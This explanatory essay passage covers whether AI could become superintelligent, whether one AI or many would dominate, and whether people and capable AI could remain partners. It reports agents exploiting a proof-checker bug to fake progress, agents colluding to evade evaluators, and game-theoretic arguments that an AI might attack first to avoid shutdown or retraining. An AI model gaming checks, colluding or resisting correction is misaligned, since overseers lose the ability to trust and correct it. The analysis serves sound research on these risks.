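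| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation lead people to limit AI | Economic and military competition |

They leave open how much each bottleneck matters. For six of the seven, the counters rely at least partly on AI. That is reasonable if AI is already good enough to help when the bottleneck appears, but several counters could fail together if AI turned out to be a poor researcher.

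The evaluation problem may be the most serious for recursive self-improvement, because a system that improves itself needs some way to tell improvements from mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, which appeared to be making excellent progress by the checker's measure. Some agents warned the others about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

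### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, formulated the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that an AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine existing concepts but cannot invent basic new ones. He argues that computation alone cannot create a new concept, because that requires an agent with experience to connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, language models pass many tests because people already understand the material in them, and the models' progress may slow once that material runs out.

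To illustrate the idea, Genewein and colleagues imagine that developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but that all the science in it dated from before Isaac Newton. The model would have no concept of universal gravitation or electromagnetism, and no calculus. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

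That is probably true, but it would also be true of any person. Newton grew up with pre-Newtonian books and did not discover general relativity. Physicists needed more than two centuries after his *Principia* to do that, and they had telescopes, laboratories and one another's mistakes to learn from. A fairer comparison would let many copies of the model work with instruments for a long time. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a better test, in which an AI would be given only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s to see whether it came up with general relativity. He said that AI at the time clearly could not.

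The hypothesized barrier would rule out only the third of the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity. The first, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The second, exploratory creativity, finds something new within an existing framework, as the program AlphaGo did in 2016 with a Go move that surprised experts. The third, transformative creativity, produces a new framework, such as relativity.

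A machine that couldn't get past this barrier could still surpass people by a wide margin, because most human work does not require a scientific revolution. Overcoming the barrier might also be slow, because new concepts in physics or biology need testing in the physical world, and faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or biological processes.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics now provides some evidence about the barrier. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant field, and human mathematicians substantially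 improved its result within weeks. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. One concerned a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, described "a complicated mix of feelings".

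Two later results are more important. The first concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers and makes up most of the work of training a neural network. The standard method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers hoped to reach 2, the lowest value possible in principle, as Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that AI has shown the exponent to be exactly 2.25. OpenAI published a faster method in October and, on 24 November, an AI-generated proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

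The other result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that distinguishing puzzles in which some solution fits nearly all the clues from those in which no solution fits more than a few is NP-hard. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

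Nobody knew the answers before these proofs, so AI can do more than repeat what people already know, and it is hard to explain all of its progress as mastery of existing human knowledge. But people had posed both problems and supplied the definitions, and a proof checker can confirm whether a formal argument works. In Boden's terms, the work is at least exploratory. Whether it is transformative depends partly on what mathematicians do with it. Mathematical concepts often begin as tools for solving one problem, as the concept of a group did in Évariste Galois's work on equations. If researchers start asking new questions about the construction, it will be hard to deny that a machine has contributed a new concept.

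Mathematics cannot test the other half of Lerchner's argument, which is about forming concepts from raw experience of the physical world. The proofs therefore weaken the case for an abstraction barrier in mathematics but leave it largely untested in the natural sciences.

They also support Walsh's argument that a superhuman intelligence would still face problems it could not solve well, even approximately. A common reply is that good approximations are usually available. No computer can play provably perfect chess, for example, but computers play well enough to beat everyone. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture limits how widely that reply applies. One problem it affects is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the proof implies that guaranteeing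 any more is NP-hard. This limit would also apply to successors of the AI that proved the conjecture, but typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones, so it does not show that a superintelligence would fail at any particular practical task.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement can take several forms. AI can write better code or design better chips for the next system. It can also produce better training data, which is how the program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without any change to its design. Groups of AIs might also improve by dividing up their work and using the time they save to specialise further. Genewein and colleagues think that weak versions of recursive self-improvement already exist, with people still involved at most stages.

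*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measures the ability that Walsh thought machines lacked. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power for experiments as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, meaning it needed less than half as much to get as far. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

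The result also bears on the argument that research gets harder, because better judgement makes each experiment more useful. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments is only one part of research. It would not be surprising if the doubling continued for three more months, but projecting it ten years ahead would be the kind of extrapolation that once predicted an infinite population. The test also does not show that a model with better research judgement would build a successor whose judgement is better by the same proportion, which the proportionality thesis requires.

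Evidence from inside a leading company is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) described a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

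Bottlenecks could easily explain this. If writing code took up 30 per cent of a research project and AI made it instant, the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. The gain might be smaller still if people had to spend longer checking the code.

The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If research gets harder every year and AI's help makes up for it, progress will stay on trend when it would otherwise have slowed. He may also have meant the term more loosely, to include AI that produces training data, for example. Either way, steady progress with heavy use of AI is not yet an explosion, and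 it doesn't show that AI's help is worthless.

### Uneven ability

A machine that proves famous conjectures can still make elementary mistakes. Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

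Small failure rates add up in long tasks. If a machine got each step of a 20-step job right 97 per cent of the time, it would complete the whole job without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time, assuming that the errors were independent and nobody caught them. This figure is only an illustration, because a machine that checks its own work will do better. Even so, an AI could perform very well on average and still be a poor choice to run a power station alone.

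One party is clearly "more capable" than another only if it is better at everything. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a machine scores 10 at mathematics and 2 at seeing, and a person scores 5 at both. The machine wins on a plain average, by 6 to 5. If seeing counts double, the person wins, by 5 to about 4.7. Genewein and colleagues base their notion of intelligence on average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. They accept that two systems with similar scores could have very different strengths. An average may also be the wrong measure for judging who would end up in charge. A party with a modest average could win a conflict if it excelled at the few things that decided it, such as persuasion or cyberattack, while a single weakness could make a party with a very high average lose.

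People can also use the machines. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians with AI tools have done in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months. An AI that easily outperforms an unaided person might therefore have little or no lead over a person with a similar AI. This is why Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparing the machine with experts who have only the technology of 2010.

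They also consider a much stricter definition, under which an AI is superintelligent only when it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. In chess, strong players working with programs could beat the programs alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but human help now adds very little. The human improvements to the Erdős result suggest that mathematics had not reached that point by May 2026.

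Even then, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it would take people to get the AI to do work that people find useful and worthwhile. This gives people a role that does not depend on outthinking the machine, but only as long as the machine works towards what they want.

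## Would there be one dominant AI or many?

A machine could be far more capable than any person and still be unable to rule, because other machines of similar ability might stop it. Whether one AI would dominate therefore depends mostly on how far it could get ahead of its rivals. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN examined what could keep that lead small. The paper first appeared in Japanese in 2018.

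### Takahashi's four scenarios

- Singleton: one AI keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Multipolar: no technical limit rules out a singleton, but treaties, politics or the AIs' dealings with one another stop any of them from getting that far. A shift in power or a terrorist attack could still upset this.
- Ecosystem: technical limits stop every AI short of a decisive strategic advantage. Many autonomous AIs depend on one another and people depend on them, so nobody can switch the network off, just as nobody could do without the power grid.
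- Upper bound: machines never reach human-level cognition or learn to act without human instructions.

AI has since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, so the upper-bound scenario already looks wrong about AI's thinking, at least in mathematics. It might still be right about AI acting without instructions.

Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, requiring effective countermeasures against every move an opponent could make. Conquerors have rarely had countermeasures that complete. Cortés fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses in 1520 but conquered it a year later. An AI that fell short of Takahashi's standard might therefore still be able to take over.

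Two of his starting assumptions also make a singleton less likely: that new technology eventually spreads to everyone, and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Both describe much of economic history reasonably well, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would dispute them, since a self-reinforcing lead might not shrink.

### Six constraints

Takahashi identifies six constraints that could determine which scenario comes about. The table gives the most likely result if each one holds.

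| Constraint | What holds machines back | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Engineers cannot build a machine that copes with unfamiliar situations by itself | Upper bound, unless a simpler machine can redesign itself and get past the obstacle |
| Self-improvement | An AI cannot design a better AI than itself | Ecosystem if people can build autonomous AIs; otherwise upper bound |
| Energy efficiency | Thinking far beyond the human level takes too much energy | Ecosystem |
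| Physical infrastructure | Better hardware requires slow physical experiments | Ecosystem, unless one AI gains control of most existing computers |
| Relative advantage | A big lead in computing power gives only a small lead in foresight | Ecosystem, unless a chance lead becomes permanent |
| Locality | Signals take time to travel, so an AI spread over a large area reacts slowly | Ecosystem |

If none of these constraints holds, a singleton is possible. Takahashi thinks the result might then depend on whether people can design AIs that do not keep acquiring resources. If they can, the world may stay multipolar.

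How hard it is for an AI to improve itself depends partly on how much its parts affect one another. Suppose an AI has ten parts, each with ten possible designs. If every part affects all the others, finding the best combination could mean testing ten billion machines. If the parts are nearly independent, the AI can improve them one at a time and needs only about a hundred tests. Nobody has shown that a mind at or above the human level can be divided into nearly independent parts.

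The physical constraint mainly causes delay. Simulations could rarely replace the experiments, because simulating matter in enough detail usually takes longer than running the experiment.

### The energy needed to think

Takahashi's energy argument starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. The limit is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this gives

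1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

That matches Takahashi's figure, but some of his other numbers are inaccurate. He gives the energy of one switching operation in a modern chip as 10⁻¹⁷ joules and calls this about 10,000 times the limit, when it is about 3,500 times. He also estimates that a calculation with ten-bit precision erases roughly 10 to 33 bits and that this requires about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. It should require between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ joules, at least ten times less.

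These errors do not weaken his argument. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. The corrected minimum is about 10,000 times lower, so a machine that matches the brain on the same power is even further within physical limits than he thought.

Existing chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy used by one calculation with 16-bit numbers at about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A machine that did 10¹⁶ of these calculations a second would use 1,500 watts, 150 times as much as Takahashi's brain. Moving data would add a good deal, since reading one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by several orders of magnitude.

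Even if each such machine needed 1,500 watts for its calculations, a one-gigawatt data centre could supply more than 600,000 of them. Energy is therefore more an expense than a strict limit. It still makes a sudden takeover harder, because an AI that needed a thousand times more computing power would have to get hold of power stations, and its rivals could see it doing so. Reversible computing, which doesn't erase information, could in theory avoid the Landauer limit, but nobody knows when it will be practical.

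### What a lead in computing power is worth

To suppress its rivals, an AI would have to predict their actions, and the consequences, further ahead than they could react. The computing power needed grows quickly with each step ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A player with a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent would see only three moves further.

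Takahashi concludes that an AI would need an overwhelming lead in computing power to be sure of dominating. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival one year behind would have about a tenth of the effective computing power and look ahead one fewer move. A lead helps much more on some easier problems. If the work grows with the cube of the number of variables, an AI with a thousand times the computing power can handle ten times as many variables.

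A small lead in foresight can also give a large strategic advantage. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree, which would rarely change an outcome. In chess, the same increase was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, enough to make a player about a four-to-one favourite. A hundredfold increase would make the odds about sixteen to one. Chess rewards foresight because both players can see the whole board and one mistake can lose the game. The advantage should be smaller in war and business, which involve more luck and hidden information. But an opponent, unlike the weather, can exploit any bad forecast.

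The locality constraint limits what an AI can gain by making more copies of itself. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so copies on opposite sides need at least 133 milliseconds to exchange a question and an answer. That is longer than the human brain's response time, which Takahashi puts at about 100 milliseconds. The copies can act without consulting one another, but then they may work from different information. This constraint would matter in a contest that lasted a fraction of a second, such as some cyberattacks, but hardly at all in building factories or winning political support, which take months or longer.

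One AI could still come to dominate by chance, despite all of these constraints. Suppose one AI happens to get well ahead, and its rivals need a year to catch up. Its lead becomes permanent if it can use that lead to cripple them or seize most of the world's computers within nine months, but disappears if doing so would take eighteen. Takahashi compares a permanent lead to a "frozen accident", a term biologists use for features such as the genetic code, which may have begun by chance and then become almost impossible to change.

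The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but it did not turn that lead into permanent supremacy. An AI that gained a lead might hold it for much less than four years, but it might also need much less time to make its supremacy permanent.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs to build a single all-purpose AI. He describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited job. Some develop new services, so together they can eventually do anything a general AI could. A superhuman translation service might know a great deal about history and chemistry, but its only job would be to translate the text it was given, and it would gain nothing by seizing power.

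Many people in AI safety had assumed that a group of highly intelligent systems would in effect be one agent. Drexler thinks the case for this is extremely weak. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents into one aim, and agents that each act rationally can still work against one another. People can also ask one system a question and have a competing system check the answer, which would be pointless if the two were a single agent.

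Drexler also points out that Bostrom's "superpowers", such as exceptional skill at hacking or strategy, are relative by definition. An AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so no two AIs can have the same superpower at once. A machine could be better at hacking than everyone alive today and still not have a hacking superpower in a world full of similar machines. But he accepts that rapid, automated AI research could open wide gaps between competing groups and concentrate these abilities in whichever group was ahead.

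AI has not developed quite as he described. A single language model can now translate, write software and discuss law, and companies sell general-purpose agents built on such models. Human oversight is slow and expensive, so Genewein and colleagues expect developers to keep moving towards more autonomous systems.

His general picture may still hold because of cost. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They expect this to produce a market of many specialised agents, whose combined abilities might reach the level of AGI before any single system does. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI".

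For example, one agent could take an order for a financial report and have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. The first would then write up the results in a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The cost argument is convincing for ordinary work but weaker for a struggle for power. A government might use a cheap model to process tax returns but pay whatever it took to have the best model in a war. Cheap specialized models could therefore do most of the world's work while a single expensive system held most of the world's military power.

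### When a group acts as one

Several AIs can also form what the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call a group agent, such as a company, whose beliefs and aims can differ from those of its members. Suppose three AIs run an investment fund that buys a business only if its price is low and its accounts are sound. They vote on the two questions separately:

| | Is the price low? | Are the accounts sound? | Would it buy? |
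|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2 | Yes | No | No |
| AI 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the three AIs think the price is low and most think the accounts are sound, so the fund buys the business, although two of the three would have turned it down. Checking how each AI behaves by itself would not be enough to predict what the fund does.

Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AGIs could become superintelligent in this way even if no member were much more capable than a person. AIs have some advantages over people in forming such groups. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Many of the employees could also be copies of the same model, but it is less clear how much copies would gain by working together, because human groups benefit from members who know different things.

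Genewein and colleagues suggest that a society of superintelligent AIs might consist of a few enormous collectives of nearly identical members, or of a market in which very different AIs compete. If one collective dominated, it would be close to a singleton, however many members it had. Takahashi's scenarios therefore depend on how many independent groups there are, which we can't learn by counting AIs.

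People might not notice when a capable group had formed, and developers who tested each agent separately would miss it. Patchwork AGI could develop gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks to existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. A group that included people could still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the AIs set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

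### Would many AIs be safer for people?

The best reason to prefer many AIs is that they could check one another. Drexler argues that many AIs would find it hard to deceive people together if they had different training and roles and any one of them could expose the plan. It would also help if each handled a single question without remembering earlier ones, because they would then have little chance to build trust in one another.

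The strength of this argument depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose that ten AIs review a plan, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along with a deception. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten go along is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 80 per cent, the same as with one reviewer. Copies are attractive to a company because they work together well, but this also makes them bad at checking one another.

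Groups of AIs have already behaved in both ways. The researchers who ran the simulated mathematics conference of 2026 thought that the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or alert a person. Genewein and colleagues add that such referees would themselves have to resist persuasion and collusion. In other cases, groups of agents that could not reach a goal by the usual methods began to coordinate on unexpected methods that their automated evaluators were not designed to detect. So some AIs may well object to misconduct, but somebody has to give them a way to stop or report it.

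AIs that do not collude could still harm people by competing. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading. Such a crash can happen even if no program is designed to cause one. Markets of AI agents could fail in a similar way, and the damage could spread to people who had never used an agent.

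Competition could also widen inequality. Early research cited in *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A 1 per cent advantage on one purchase would hardly matter, but assistants might negotiate constantly, over everything from holidays to wages, and people with the best ones would get the better deal nearly every time.

Safety can be a disadvantage in such a market. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that an agent may lose business to less regulated agents if strict safety certification makes it slower and more expensive to run. If certification added 5 per cent to costs and sellers normally made a profit of 3 per cent, a certified agent would lose money at the usual price. The problem would largely disappear if customers paid extra for safety or the law required every seller to be certified.

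One proposed remedy is to keep markets of AI agents partly separate from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend restricting agents' access to the internet and requiring human approval before their transactions affect the outside world. But agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and requiring a person to approve them all would remove most of the benefit. Sealing the market off completely would be safer but would make it nearly useless. Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single company or government controls how separate the two economies are, so each has a reason to connect its own agents and hope that others will be more careful.

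Accidents and abuses might be more frequent with many AIs than with a single well-behaved one, but if a single AI went wrong, perhaps nobody could correct it. Which risk is greater depends largely on whether the other AIs could stop a dangerous one. If attacking is much easier than defending, one bad system among thousands could cause a catastrophe. Drexler thinks people could prepare for this before building any dangerous agents, by having superintelligent services search for possible attacks and design defences with a wide margin of safety. These defences would include surveillance and, if necessary, limits on the physical resources that untrusted parties could own.

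That might work, but security services able to restrain every other AI would hold great power themselves. If one organisation ran them all, that organisation would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Dividing them among several organisations would avoid this only if those organisations could restrain one another and still act together against a dangerous AI.

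## Could people and far more capable machines remain partners?

Even if many AIs kept one another in check, people might be much weaker than any of them, so a good relationship would need some basis other than equal strength. Writers have suggested three reasons why mutualism, a relationship that leaves both sides better off, might last between people and advanced AI: the machines will go on needing people, the law will protect both sides, or the machines will care what happens to people.

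### Staying needed

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are best at relative to their other options, even if somebody else could do it better.

In his example, a fixed amount of computing power lets an AI either hold a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but each appointment it holds means giving up $2,000 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, together they produce $2,200, so it pays to employ the person.

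The argument from comparative advantage works only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. Smith complained in a 2026 repost that many readers had missed this condition. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and labour needed to keep them became more valuable for other purposes, and their numbers collapsed. If anyone could turn energy directly into more AI, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith doubts that this will happen, because chip factories are a tighter limit than energy and governments would probably step in. But he now presents the essay as a case for a legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use.

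Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much the work will pay. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that most of the gains could go to the owners of capital. Suppose computing power became so plentiful that the amount needed for one AI medical appointment could earn only $50 in its best other use. If five appointments with a human doctor were as good as one with the AI, nobody would pay the doctor more than $10 per appointment.

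Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which increases the demand for AI and keeps its time expensive. That may be right, but only if demand keeps up with the supply of computing power, and comparative advantage alone cannot ensure that.

### Living under the same law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people would want low prices and protection from theft, and few would look for short, sickly neighbours or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought that people could live on "retirement income" from their property among vastly more capable robots, if the robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers, he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people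 who look, talk and act differently.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept this and still think law is easier to achieve. A reader of his post raised a harder problem. If engineers can make robots value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. If they can't, the robots need some other reason to obey.

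Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for that reason in self-interest. Today an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has every reason to switch off or retrain one with the wrong goals. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to strike first. They describe the situation with illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
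| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A contract not to attack would not help either, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

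Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, then 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than either could get from an attack.

Even with these numbers, trade does not remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting to trade, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. To avoid it, each side has to trust that the other also expects peace. The prize for winning is also fixed at 5,000, whereas an AI that could keep producing without people would go on getting richer after it won. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and limit their argument to AIs of roughly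 human ability, with wide margins above and below that level.

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports similar rights, partly because an AI that need not fear shutdown has less reason to hide its goals. One reader replied that human law works because nearly everyone wants to fit in and helps restrain the few who do not. The reader argued that if hardly any AIs cared about norms, the police and judges among them would not care either. Barnett answered that people adopted property and contracts because these worked, and that AIs with similar problems would have similar reasons to adopt them.

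Barnett may well be right that AIs would uphold a system of law among themselves, but that law might not protect people. British settlers in Australia respected one another's property while taking Aboriginal land. Hanson's hope holds only if AIs could not easily exclude people from the law's protection, or would not want to.

### Mohseni's bargaining model

Others hope that the machines will care about people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), where he considers whether trade or law could keep people well off without such care.

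The argument depends on distinguishing how well people lived before AI from how well they would live if bargaining with the AI failed. Economists call the second benchmark the disagreement point. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone prefers paying to having them broken, but he was better off before the gang arrived. Similarly, people and AI could both willingly accept an agreement that leaves people worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

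In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, and higher with its help) |
| κ (kappa) | The AI's capability: how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources |
| θ (theta) | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people's help |
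| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| α (alpha) | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal |
| δ (delta) | The fraction of their old welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ (gamma) | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from advantages such as patience and speed |

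Independence, alignment and bargaining power run from 0 to 1. People's welfare is

u_H = 1 − e^(−sx),

so each extra bit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI they had everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gave them 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. The AI's output is κ(1 − x) if people get at least x̄, and only θ times as much if they do not. Its payoff is a weighted average of that output and people's welfare:

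u_A = (1 − α) × output + α × u_H.

If bargaining fails, people get (1 − δ) × 0.632. The AI gets what it could achieve with all the resources and no human help, minus γκ. Mohseni usually sets γ to zero. The two sides then settle on the share that maximises

(people's gain)^(1−p) × (the AI's gain)^p,

where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. This is a standard formula from bargaining theory, and it does not require the two sides literally to negotiate.

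### What exchange can secure

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so s = 10. People then need a tenth of the resources to match their old welfare, since 10x = 1 gives x = 0.1.

An AI that cares nothing for people (α = 0) will give them that tenth only if their help is worth more. Working with them, it produces κ(1 − x). With all the resources and no help, it produces κθ. It gains from working with people only if x is less than 1 − θ. Since people need more than 0.1 to be better off than before, exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.9 (assuming x̄ is no more than 0.1). Capability (κ) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so even an enormously capable AI could still be a partner if it needed people enough.

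People can get a good deal from an AI that needs them, but they are not guaranteed one. Suppose an AI depends completely on people (θ = 0), who need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working and would lose half their old welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, people would get about 25 per cent of the resources and a welfare of 0.92. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, they would get little more than 5 per cent and a welfare of 0.39, about 38 per cent below where they started. The AI would give them only enough to keep them working, as the only employer in a town might.

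Competition between AIs for human help would raise its price, but no higher than 1 − θ, which is all the help would be worth to them. Legal rights to trade would not raise that limit. If θ reached 1, people would have nothing to sell that an AI indifferent to them would buy.

People could also rely on their ability to do damage. With a fully independent AI and s = 10, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. If they could always destroy 5 units, that would be half the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only a tenth at a capability of 50, when the threat would become too weak, and 0.5 per cent at 1,000. Even a strong enough threat would not support mutualism, because the AI would do better without people.

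### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent, partnership requires some alignment. To leave people a tenth of the resources instead of nothing, an AI with a capability of 100 gives up 10 units of output, and people gain 0.632. It will do this only if it gives their welfare enough weight. In general, the condition is

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H),

where x_h is the share people need to match their old welfare, here 0.1, and b_H is that welfare, 0.632. The required alignment is at least 0.61 at a capability of 10, 0.94 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000, under any rule for dividing the gains. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the figures rise to 0.73, 0.96 and just over 0.99.

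These numbers depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff, so developers could not use an alignment of 0.94 as a target score on a test. Mohseni relies instead on the trend that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

### Promises, copies and scarce supplies

People might try to settle the terms in advance, while the AI still needs them. In Mohseni's two-period model, people choose after the first period whether to keep the current arrangement or let the AI become more capable and independent. They will halt progress if they expect a worse deal later, even if a different deal would have benefited both sides. The AI could avoid this by promising them a good share, but the promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it once the AI is stronger.

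In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni varies its later independence and bargaining power. With no alignment, people halted progress at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of cases. With an alignment of 0.8, the share rose to 86 per cent, because a kinder AI gave people a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose. The share fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while people can still halt progress, but any such arrangement would have to hold an AI that might later outthink the people enforcing it.

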